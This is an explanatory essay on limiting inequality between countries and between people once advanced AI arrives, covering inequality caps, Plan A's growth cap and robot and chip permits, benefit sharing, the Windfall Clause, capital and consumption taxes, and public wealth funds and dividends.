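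Looking only at the Montreal Protocol, CERN and Intelsat would probably make someone too optimistic about international agreements. Nearly universal membership and money for poorer countries, for example, aren't enough to make a treaty work. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had both, but the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and world emissions kept rising. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

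Famous successes may also have dealt with easier problems. Governments tend to sign treaties that require what they were already fairly willing to do, so a treaty's good record may owe more to its subject than to its voting rules or fund. And people forget many of the failures. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best comparison to the Baruch Plan may be the proposals, made between 1920 and 1945, to put aviation under international control, which hardly anyone now remembers.

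## Limiting inequality between countries

The Washington Naval Treaty fixed the relative sizes of five navies. An AI agreement could in principle do the same for economies through an *inequality cap*, which would keep one country's output or income from exceeding a set multiple of another's. No published proposal on advanced AI appears to include such a cap. The closest proposals would either limit how fast every economy may grow or give other countries part of the gains.

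Older plans for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries also relied on growth and transfers. The Club of Rome's *Reshaping the International Order* (1976), written by about twenty experts led by the economist Jan Tinbergen, called for better distribution and expected this to require considerable growth. In 1980 a commission under Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, asked rich countries to transfer vast amounts of goods and services. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books predicted that hundreds of millions of people would still be destitute many years into the twenty-first century.

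Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Poverty fell a great deal after 1980, but mainly because the economies of China and other Asian countries grew. A United Nations target from 1970 asks rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid, and most have never reached it.

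### What each rule would do

Suppose Country A produces 100 a year and Country B, with the same population, produces 20. AI then doubles A's output while B's stays the same. Different rules would leave the two countries with different incomes:

| Rule | A pays B | A has | B has | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth cap of one doubling a year | 0 | 200 | 20 | 10 to 1 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 25 | 5 | 195 | 25 | 7.8 to 1 |
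| Benefit sharing, 10 percent of A's gain | 10 | 190 | 30 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Inequality cap of 5 to 1 | 16.7 | 183.3 | 36.7 | 5 to 1 |

The growth cap doesn't help B, because A has stayed within it. The guaranteed minimum helps B now but would matter less and less as A grew. Only the inequality cap keeps the ratio between A and B at its old level.

If the cap is R to 1, A has to pay

T = (A − R × B) / (R + 1)

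This leaves B with 1/(R + 1) of what the two countries produce together, or one-sixth when R is 5. As long as the cap binds, A keeps five-sixths of anything extra it produces, so it still has a good reason to grow. But B keeps only one-sixth of anything extra it produces, so its government would gain little by building up industry and might even prefer to understate its income.

Benefit sharing can work almost like a cap if the payment is a fixed share of A's whole output. If A always gives B 10 percent, the ratio between them can approach 9 to 1 but never pass it, however much A's output grows. A fixed sum, or a share of one company's profits, sets no such limit.

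The drafters of a cap would also have to decide what to compare. Income per person matters most for living standards, and total output matters most for military power. How countries rank by total output also depends on how it is measured. At market exchange rates, the American economy is about one and a half times as large as China's, but after adjusting for local prices, China's is about a third larger, so each government could cite a measure that puts the other ahead.

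### Plan A's growth cap

Plan A comes closest to limiting the gap between the leading states. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, countries would limit their growth to one doubling a year. To explain the purpose of this limit, Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the American economy growing by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's, and the United States could easily overpower China.

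The example assumes that the two start at the same size. Each year the American economy becomes 2.5 times as large and the Chinese one twice as large, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25. After ten years it is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3. The same calculation gives very different results for other pairs of growth rates:

| Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Ratio after ten years, from equal size |
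|---|---|---|
| 150% | 100% | 9.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 100% | 80% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 18 to 1 |
| 100% | 3% | 762 to 1 |

The cap prevents the first case by limiting both countries to 100 percent. It allows the last three, two of which end with a wider gap than the first, because a cap restrains only countries that would otherwise exceed it and does not speed up the rest.

When both countries grow at the maximum rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same, but the difference grows. If the economies start at 2 and 1 and double every year, they will reach 2,048 and 1,024 after ten years, and the difference will have grown from 1 to 1,024. The smaller country might not feel much safer, because a surplus that could once have paid for one extra fleet could now pay for a thousand.

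Many countries would probably grow more slowly than the cap allows. A robot that costs $20,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $60,000, but not one who earns $3,000. Poor countries also have less capital and less reliable electricity, so they would tend to automate later. Suppose two economies are the same size, and one starts doubling every year while the other doesn't grow for five years and then does the same. The first will then be 32 (2⁵) times as large as the second for as long as both keep doubling. If growth were capped at 20 percent a year, the same delay would make the first only about 2.5 times as large. A growth cap can therefore limit inequality between rich and poor countries, but it would have to be much lower than Plan A's.

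A uniform cap on growth could also prevent a poor country from catching up. If the leader doubles its output every year and no country may grow faster, a country with a tenth of the leader's output will never have more than a tenth. The parties could exempt poorer members, just as the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. If an exempt country tripled its output each year while the leader's doubled, it would close a tenfold gap in just under six years.

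Whether anyone needs such a cap depends on whether an early lead in AGI would last, which RAND describes as a matter of debate.

### Permits for chips and robots

Plan A limits AI chips and robots, which very fast growth would need, because a government cannot order an economy to grow by exactly 100 percent. It does this through a *cap-and-trade* system like those that many countries use for carbon emissions. The parties agree on how many robots and chips each country may have. Each government issues that number of permits, and a company needs a permit for every robot it runs. Companies can buy and sell permits, so the price rises until demand matches the supply. If a permit costs $200,000, a car maker that expects to earn $300,000 from another robot will buy one, but a laundry that expects to earn $150,000 will not.

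In theory, permits can limit computation without doing companies much harm. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) models companies trading permits and finds that rational companies would use less computation with the system than without it, and that some might be better off. The model doesn't cover rival governments, which might not follow the rules.

Descriptions of Plan A's limit differ. The 80,000 Hours summary applies "one doubling a year" to the economy, while in the interview Kokotajlo applies it to chips and robots. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage of the plan that allows the production of robots and computing power to grow fourfold a year, or two doublings. These limits can coexist. If robots produced a fifth of a country's output and nothing else changed, quadrupling the robots would raise output by only 60 percent. In the plan's story, American output grows by a little over 80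 percent a year from 2033, just under the ceiling of one doubling.

In 2032, the plan allows the United States 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. A robot permit costs around $200,000, so permits for all 80 million would be worth $16 trillion, about half of current annual US GDP. The reviewer expects the real price to be higher.

Such a price implies that the cap would hold back a lot of growth. *The industrial explosion* suggests that it might not at first. It estimates that fully automated robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. If so, a cap of one doubling a year would hardly slow the first generation of these factories, and a cap of two doublings would not slow them at all. The cap would start to slow growth once the technology improved.

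AI-driven industry would also have to stay inside special economic zones, where every party could monitor it. Inspectors could count the robots there and look for signs that someone was using medical technology to make a biological weapon.

### Dividing the permits

The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because no division looks natural to both sides. China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States and about four times as many people. If the United States had 80 million permits, China would get 80 million under an equal split, about 330 million under a split by population, and about 400 million under a split by existing robots. China would object to the equal split, and the United States would object to the split by existing robots.

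Kokotajlo says the United States would lock in some of its lead in computing power, partly to make up for losing its lead in algorithms. He has no strong view on the exact terms and would leave them to the negotiators. Under this part of Plan A, the treaty would preserve an inequality between the two states, so the growth cap would slow the widening of the gap but not close it.

The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the first deal and adding them a year or two later. The two countries would also have to agree on what a robot is. A definition that covered only machines with arms and legs would leave out driverless lorries and automated warehouses, and companies would build more of those. American politics could make agreement harder if Democrats ask for a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans ask for a loose one to create wealth.

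Poorer countries could earn income by selling permits to richer ones. At the American rate of one robot for about every four people, a country of 10 million would have about 2.4 million permits. It could not use most of them, but even at a tenth of Plan A's price, the permits would be worth about $4,700 per inhabitant. However, every permit it sold would let a richer country build another robot, widening the gap in industrial and military power. If the parties cared mostly about that gap, they would have to forbid or limit such sales.

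### Sharing income, access or technology

Countries could share income from company profits or taxes, access to AI systems, or the chips, data and expertise to build new ones. Dennis and colleagues find that some people want benefit sharing to reduce poverty, while others want it to give poorer countries more control over the technology. Governments with advanced AI may support it mainly to gain allies and customers.

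Money is the safest thing to share because it isn't enough on its own to train a model, but it leaves the recipient as dependent as before. Chips and expertise could make the recipient independent, but they could also help it build something dangerous or join the race to develop advanced AI. Access to a model falls between the two in both risk and independence. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways the United States could control this access, such as offering models one to three generations old, limiting their speed, filtering their answers and keeping the right to switch them off.

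*Sharing the AI Windfall* treats benefit sharing mainly as an incentive for restraint. Allies might get monitored access to the best American models in return for stopping the spread of AI weapons. The essay distinguishes this from *power sharing*, in which the recipient gains real strength relative to the giver, for instance through a say in how the most advanced models are used. It argues that ordinary benefits probably would not persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI. China could fear that the United States would break its promise, leaving China with neither the benefits nor its own programme.

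A benefit that the United States could not withdraw would ease this fear but might shift the balance of power. The essay recommends small, reversible steps and valuable assets held in escrow, which a party would lose if it broke the agreement. It notes that even these may fail once one state is close to a decisive advantage.

For poorer countries, the danger is more like that of foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect that American and Chinese offers would strengthen the two leaders and force other countries to choose a side. *The perpetual technological cage* predicts that the leaders would offer other countries limited money and technology, then stop them, by force if necessary, from ever building superintelligence.

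Two groups of countries are already forming. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026 under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of AI technology. A month later, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and ten African states, agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists the members. Competition between the groups might bring poorer countries better offers, as rivalry between blocs sometimes did during the Cold War, if those countries could still deal with both.

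Benefit sharing might also be unnecessary, because software spreads easily and people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously but point out that many people lack computers or reliable internet access. Robots and power stations will also spread more slowly than chatbots.

### What a 10 percent share would pay

MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" is unusual in giving specific numbers for benefit sharing. It reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. These countries would divide half of this equity equally and the other half in proportion to population.

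If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, each would get 5/193 percent of the equity from the equal half, or about 0.026 percent. For every $1 trillion of profit that the project paid out, this would bring each state $259 million. The other half would come to $50 billion for 8.3 billion people, or about $6 each. Small states would do far better per person than large ones:

| Per $1 trillion of profit | Population | From the equal half | From the population half | Total per person |
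|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $259 million | $60,000 | $25,900 |
| Nigeria | 240 million | $259 million | $1.4 billion | $7.10 |
| India | 1.47 billion | $259 million | $8.9 billion | $6.20 |

The money would go to governments, and the draft does not require them to pass it on. The United States, with 52 percent of the equity, would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 for each American. That is about 240 times as much per person as India would get, although the United States would be earning a return on money it had invested, while the reserved shares appear to be free.

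To pay everyone $1,000 a year from the population half alone, the project would need a yearly profit of $166 trillion, more than the whole world now produces. This is conceivable if AI multiplies world output, but the founders would then gain vastly more. The reserve is a payment to outsiders for staying out of the race and would do little to limit inequality.

MacAskill also proposes offering countries in good standing cheap access to some models, trade in AI products, a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty, and a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". Access and trade would probably be worth more to most of these countries than the equity. But the project's members would decide who was in good standing, and a country that lost this status would also lose all AI-related trade. Outsiders would therefore have a strong reason not to offend the United States.

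### Seabed minerals and genetic resources

Governments have previously promised to share the gains from a new resource. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed, outside any country's territory, to be "the common heritage of mankind". A company that wanted to mine them would have to offer the International Seabed Authority two sites of equal value. The Authority would keep one for poorer countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The original rules also limited production, partly to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms.

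The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. To bring them in, a 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. Most of them then joined, but the United States did not. Thirty years later the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but nobody had begun commercial mining, so there were no profits to share. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law, which would bypass the Authority.

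The countries with the technology weakened the terms until joining required little of them, and the most powerful one still stayed out. Nobody yet owned the resource or made money from it. AI companies already have owners, customers and large revenues, so their governments would have more to lose by sharing.

Genetic resources, such as crop varieties and microbes, gave poorer countries a stronger claim, because many of the resources come from their territory. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 recognised each state's rights over its genetic resources and promised a fair share of the benefits from using them. But a company can often find the same species in another country, or work from a published genetic sequence. A separate treaty of 2001 created a common pool of crop seeds. A company that uses the pool to breed a new variety, and then stops others from breeding with it, has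 to pay 0.77 percent of its sales. The first such payment, in 2018, was about $119,000.

Wiaterek and Snoeij conclude that this kind of sharing has rarely reduced imbalances of power. They point out that poorer countries usually provide their genetic material without getting the resulting medicines, and that few have gained much from the UN's promise that space exploration would benefit everyone.

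Influenza is a partial exception. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under a framework that governments adopted in 2011, companies that use the organisation's influenza network together pay about $28 million a year, half of the network's running costs. Vaccine makers also promise the organisation part of their production in a pandemic, though we won't know whether they will keep that promise until one occurs. Indonesia got a better deal for poorer countries because it could withhold samples that other countries needed.

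A few countries outside the United States and China have similar leverage over AI. The Netherlands and South Korea have it through their role in the chip supply, and Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might have it as a very large market. Most poor countries have neither a role in the chip supply nor many paying customers, so they would depend on others to bargain for them.

### Sovereignty, enforcement and lost growth

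A limit on growth would reach much further into a country's affairs than a limit on missiles. Gromyko complained in 1947 that an atomic authority could interfere in the whole Soviet economy, and a treaty that set the number of robots would invite the same complaint. Plan A answers that each country would keep its own regulators and that the limits would apply only in the special zones. This would be reassuring at first, but if robots came to do most of the work, the zones would contain most of the economy.

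American law is another obstacle. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan assumes a US president can just give orders. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, courts protect their property, Congress controls the budget, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Kokotajlo replies to such doubts that politics can change quickly. He notes that the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of a Claude model. That is good evidence that a frightened president can act fast, but a growth cap would have to survive several presidents and would cost voters money every year.

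Permits are easier to enforce than a direct cap on the ratio between incomes. Governments produce their own economic statistics, and under an inequality cap both the richer and the poorer state would have a reason to understate their incomes. Permits apply to robots and chips, which are at least physical objects, but they might eventually have to cover ordinary electronics. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, under Plan A, if the production of consumer hardware approached twice its present level, states could require permits for those chips too, or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody could train AI on them.

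Payments raise a different problem, because poorer states could not force a superpower to pay. Instead of a promise of future transfers, they could ask at the start for shares in the companies, held by a trustee in another country. A government could probably still stop the dividends, but it would have to seize property openly.

A cap on growth could sacrifice an enormous amount of output. An economy that grew at a cap of 100 percent a year for ten years would become 1,024 times as large, while one that grew by 150 percent a year would become about 9,500 times as large. The capped economy would end with roughly a ninth of the output it could have had, though it would still have grown faster than any in history. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and argued that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the dangers that come with it.

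Critics also doubt that growth would come near the cap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the plan's economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts growth of 30 to 60 percent a year under the weaker restrictions it considers likely. At those rates, a limit of one doubling a year would not slow any country's growth or stop one country from outgrowing another. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 60 percent a year and the other by 30, the first would be about eight times as large after ten years.

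An inequality cap would apply at any rate of growth, but the richer country could obey it by producing less instead of paying. In the example of Countries A and B, A would owe nothing if it stayed at 100, and B would still have 20. Both would be poorer than if A had doubled its output and paid. A treaty could discourage A from holding back its output by requiring it to pay a fixed share, however much it produced. If the share were one-sixth, A would pay B about 17 if it stayed at 100 and 33 if it doubled, so B would have good reason to want A to grow.

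## Limiting inequality between people: taxes, funds and dividends

Even if every country received a fair share of the income from AI, most of it could still go to a few people in each country. Governments usually address this kind of inequality through their own tax systems. AI could make it an international problem by shifting income from wages to capital, which is harder for a single government to tax because it can be moved abroad.

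### From wages to capital

*Capital* is anything people own that produces income, such as machines, buildings, software and company shares. Its owners now receive about a third of what the economy produces, and most of the rest goes to workers. Workers have kept a large share because it takes people to operate machines. A haulage company that buys ten more lorries has to hire ten more drivers, which pushes up drivers' wages. If the lorries drive themselves, the company's owners earn more without hiring any more drivers.

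*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that if machines replace workers, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, or on the income from it, would be practically the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The essay builds on the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, when more capital also meant higher wages, but would be right about a future in which machines replace workers.

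A difference in saving is enough to produce this result. Suppose two people both earn 20 percent a year on their capital. One is so rich that she spends almost none of her return, while the other has to live on half of his. Her capital grows by almost 20 percent a year and his by 10 percent. After 30 years, the ratio of her fortune to his will be about 14 times what it was.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses another essay's milder prediction that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, they will all earn the same return, so wealth inequality will stop changing once AI takes over all work. This assumes that people also save at the same rate, which the poor could not do if they had to live on their capital.

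The premise that workers will lose out is also uncertain. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and finds that wages tend towards the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If AI could do an accountant's job for $5,000 a year, few clients would pay an accountant much more. But people may still want human nurses or musicians. Total wages could also rise even if labour's share of output fell. If output grew tenfold while that share fell from two-thirds to one-fifth, total wages would triple.

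It is also unclear how soon this could happen. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, modelled three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year.

### What governments could still tax

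Rich countries get most of their tax revenue from wages. The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most a government could raise this way. Let *s* be labour's share of output, and let ε measure how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. The largest possible revenue from a wage tax, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

If ε is 0.5, a plausible value, the limits are as follows:

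| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% | 49% |
| 29% | 87% | 25% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

Taxes in the United States now equal about 25 percent of output. If labour's share of output fell below about 29 percent, no tax on wages could raise that much, and many more people would need help.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. A 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 percent tax on existing wealth, since someone with $100 can buy only $80 worth of goods either way. The consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. If she invests the $100 at 10 percent and spends it a year later, she can buy $88 worth of goods, 10 percent more than if she had spent it immediately. A yearly tax on investment returns would reduce that gain.

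In one model of an economy without paid work, a government could bring living standards as close to equality as it liked by raising the consumption tax and paying everyone the same amount. Real governments would face tax evasion long before the tax was high enough to do this. The United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its present taxes.

A consumption tax is a serious alternative to the tax on capital that Trammell and Patel want. It needs less agreement between states because a country can tax what its residents buy even if the seller is based abroad. But it takes nothing from a billionaire who never spends her money, so she would keep her shares, her votes in the companies and whatever political influence they bring.

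It would also miss output that no person consumes. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI companies, or AI systems themselves, reinvest most of what they produce. At that stage, they would tax AI capital directly, taking part of it each year and leaving the rest to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent.

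Suppose AI capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax. With a 4 percent tax, the capital still grows by about 15 percent a year, and so does the revenue. A 20 percent tax brings in five times as much at first, but the capital then shrinks by 4 percent a year. After about nine years, the lower tax raises more each year.

### Capital that can leave

A country that taxes capital may lose investment if other countries don't do the same. If investors can earn 9 percent after tax abroad and one country takes 40 percent of their returns, they will invest there only in projects that earn at least 15 percent before tax, and build the rest elsewhere. Today such a country can attract business with its skilled workforce, but it would have much less to offer if machines did nearly all the work. Owners can leave too, and Pueyo, in *AI*, expects the few people who still earn large incomes to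 move away from high taxes.

*Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* points out that the United States can tax the main AI laboratories or take shares in them because they are based there. Other governments can tax AI services that their residents buy, but they have little claim on the companies' worldwide profits.

The global minimum tax is the best test of whether states can coordinate on this. *Job-Less Utopia* recommends it as one of several remedies for international tax avoidance. In 2021, more than 130 countries in talks led by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed that multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country.

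If such a company earns $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, it pays $500 million there and owes a further $1 billion. The low-tax country may collect this itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. A tax haven therefore gains little by staying out of the agreement.

The EU, Britain, Japan and other countries began applying the global minimum tax on corporate profits in 2024, but the United States never adopted it. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal behind it had no force in the United States, and Congress later considered a retaliatory tax aimed at countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026, the countries in the talks accepted an arrangement that exempts American multinationals from the two rules that let governments tax profits earned in other countries.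 These companies must still pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders.

States can agree on a minimum tax and enforce it on most companies, but they made concessions to the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers. The rules will also eventually exempt profits equal to 5 percent of a company's payroll and physical assets in each country, so owning $100 billion of data centres in a tax haven could exempt $5 billion of profit a year.

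Governments have done even less about personal wealth. In 2024, Brazil asked the G20, a group of large economies, to consider the economist Gabriel Zucman's proposal that billionaires pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. The G20's leaders promised only to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively.

### Capping wealth, taxing it or sharing it

A cap on inequality between people would be a tax of nearly 100 percent on wealth above a certain line. In *Limitarianism* (2024), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends such a cap and suggests a limit of about €10 million per person. Her reasons have little to do with AI. She argues that extreme wealth undermines democracy and that the money could meet urgent needs. Piketty has proposed a yearly wealth tax that rises to 90 percent on fortunes more than 10,000 times the average, and would use the revenue to give every young adult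 some capital. In 1942, President Roosevelt asked Congress to tax away all income above $25,000 a year, roughly $500,000 in today's money. Congress refused, though the top income tax rate reached 94 percent two years later.

Someone who has reached the cap gains nothing from another successful investment, so she might stop investing, spend the money or move abroad. A cap would also raise little revenue after the first few years, because few people would still have wealth above it. Its main effect would be on who holds power, because the founder of an AI company would have to give up most of her shares, and whoever received them would get the votes.

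A progressive tax can keep large fortunes from pulling away while leaving owners a reason to invest. If a fortune earns a return *r* and the economy grows at a rate *g*, a yearly wealth tax of

(r − g) / (1 + r)

keeps the fortune at a constant share of the economy, provided its owner spends nothing. With a return of 20 percent and growth of 15 percent, the necessary rate is 4.2 percent. But the owner would keep control of her company for a long time.

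Other proposals give people part of the income or the ownership. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares them by how much control they give citizens over capital. Under a universal basic income, which Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed, the government pays everyone cash, and people influence the companies only by voting for politicians. A public wealth fund owns shares, so the state can also vote as a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves.

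Another advantage of ownership over taxation is that a shareholder remains entitled to dividends wherever the company moves. A public fund would therefore need less help from other governments than a capital tax, although a country where the company operated could still tax its profits or seize its assets.

The case for ownership depends partly on whether governments would keep supporting people whose work they no longer needed. Trammell and Ho note that democracy and the welfare state spread when industry needed healthy, educated workers, who could also strike. They mention, mainly as an illustration, that citizens could be given switches to shut down some machines in place of the power to strike. But rich countries already support elderly and disabled people whose labour employers do not value much.

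*Job-Less Utopia* predicts more confidently that a displaced majority would vote for redistribution, and that even reluctant owners would share for fear of unrest. A commenter replied that the owners could build robot armies instead. Elections might protect a basic income for a long time, but people who own shares would still have something to bargain with if elections stopped working.

### The Windfall Clause

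Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits to benefit humanity. The company calculates the amount using brackets based on its profit as a share of world output. The table applies the proposal's illustrative rates to a company that makes $3.6 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $120 trillion.

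| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2.4 trillion | 20% | $480 billion |
| Above 10% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The company would give away about $491 billion, just under 14 percent of its profit. An equal share for everyone in the world would be about $59. A company that earned $200 billion would owe only $800 million.

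Signing costs a company little while such profits look unlikely, and it might earn some goodwill. Yet Valenti observes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the idea has mostly gone unused. A government could require companies to sign, but the clause would then be a tax, and companies might move abroad to avoid it, as with other taxes.

Profit may also be the wrong thing to measure. A company that spends everything it earns on new data centres could become very powerful while reporting almost no profit. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* cites a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to tax company shares instead, because companies can manipulate their profits. Altman suggested that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their value, which they could pay in shares. If a company paid in new shares for ten years, the public would own about 22 percent of it.

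### Taxes on AI use

Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law, proposed a "modest tax on AI consumption" while running for Congress. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), this *token tax* would help pay for a dividend, as would public shares in AI companies and ending tax breaks for investment in AI that reduces work.

Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax only on consumers' use of AI. Taxing a hospital for using AI to read X-rays would make care more expensive and discourage the hospital from using a helpful tool. For the same reason, they would avoid taxing chips or robots while people still consume most of what the economy produces. A tax on consumers' use could be part of an ordinary sales tax, and a company could not escape it by moving its data centres.

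Valenti would instead charge large AI data centres a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity. At $3, a site that drew one gigawatt all year would pay about $26 million. That is too little to make a company relocate, but it also wouldn't replace anyone's wages. Vincent, in *Presumptive commons rent tax AI dividends*, would tax companies that profit from capable AI, on the assumption that such AI relies on data humanity produced together. A company could pay less by showing that it had used licensed data. The money would go to national funds or, ideally, a single international one.

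### Public wealth funds

In an April 2026 paper on industrial policy, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every American citizen a stake in the growth from AI. It later reportedly offered the Trump administration 5 percent of the company, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a fund that would distribute dividends to the public, according to Santens's *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?*.

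A large fund would change the government's incentives. If the government owned half of the leading AI companies, a treaty that limited their growth would cost it money, and voters who lived on the dividends might oppose the treaty too. A small stake would create less of this conflict but also give the public less income and influence.

Anthropic would introduce support in stages, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. It would start now with personal capital accounts and insurance against falling wages, and expand unemployment benefits if joblessness reached recession levels. It would add payments like a basic income only if unemployment rose higher than ever before.

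These plans share the gains among Americans. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend because AI could take jobs in countries that have no AI companies to tax. *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* favors a safety net for people everywhere but is very pessimistic about the prospect because American support for foreign aid has collapsed. Foreigners could also buy shares under Bostrom's open global investment proposal, but only if they had savings.

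### Plan A's citizens' dividend

Under Plan A, the US government would pay most of the fees from its chip and robot permits to American adults. Benzinga gives these amounts per year:

| | Each American adult | Each adult elsewhere, except China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $45,000 | $1,200 | 38 to 1 |
| 2035 | $1 million | $10,000 | 100 to 1 |
| 2040 | $10 million | – | – |

China is an exception because it would have an AI boom of its own. About 270 million American adults would receive $12 trillion in 2032, and 4 billion people abroad would receive nearly $5 trillion. Robot permits would raise $16 trillion of this, so chip permits would have to supply at least the remaining trillion.

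The dividend's growth is harder to believe. It would become 22 times as large between 2032 and 2035, while an economy growing by a little over 80 percent a year would become only about six times as large, so the dividend's share of American output would have to almost quadruple.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Almost everyone else would depend on the dividend or on savings, and the government that issued the permits would control most people's income. Without further safeguards, people would be as vulnerable to this control as under any other basic income.

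Under the plan, foreigners' incomes would rise but fall further behind Americans' incomes. A commenter wrote that *Job-Less Utopia* makes the foreign payment smaller only because a larger one seemed implausible. That may be realistic, but the payment would still be an American gift, which a later government could stop.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who benefits | Domestic or international |
|---|---|---|---|
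| Global minimum tax | Large multinational companies | Governments | International, with an exemption for American groups |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | People worldwide | A private promise with global reach |
| Bores's token tax | Users of AI | Americans | Domestic |
| OpenAI's and Sanders's funds | Mainly AI companies | Americans | Domestic |
| Vincent's tax | Companies that profit from AI | Members of national funds or one global fund | Either |
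| Plan A's dividend | Buyers of permits | Americans, and others to a smaller extent | Domestic payments under an international limit |

### Whether a permanent gap would matter

The average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the plan's announcement. In the plan's epilogue, everyone receives a claim to resources in space and can sell it. People who were rich before AGI could buy other people's claims to galaxies, and their descendants might stay richer than everyone else forever. Plan A presents this as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise very good future.

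One defence draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1987 that it matters whether people have enough, not whether others have more. Someone with a large house, excellent medical care and no need to work loses little if a neighbour owns a thousand such houses. Trying to redistribute existing fortunes could also turn their owners against the whole agreement.

Critics reply that resources could eventually buy years of life as well as luxuries. If people lived as long as they could pay for the energy and computing that sustained them, someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. This is very speculative. Their more ordinary objection is that rich people can use their wealth to change laws in their favour, so a gap that everyone accepted at first might grow.

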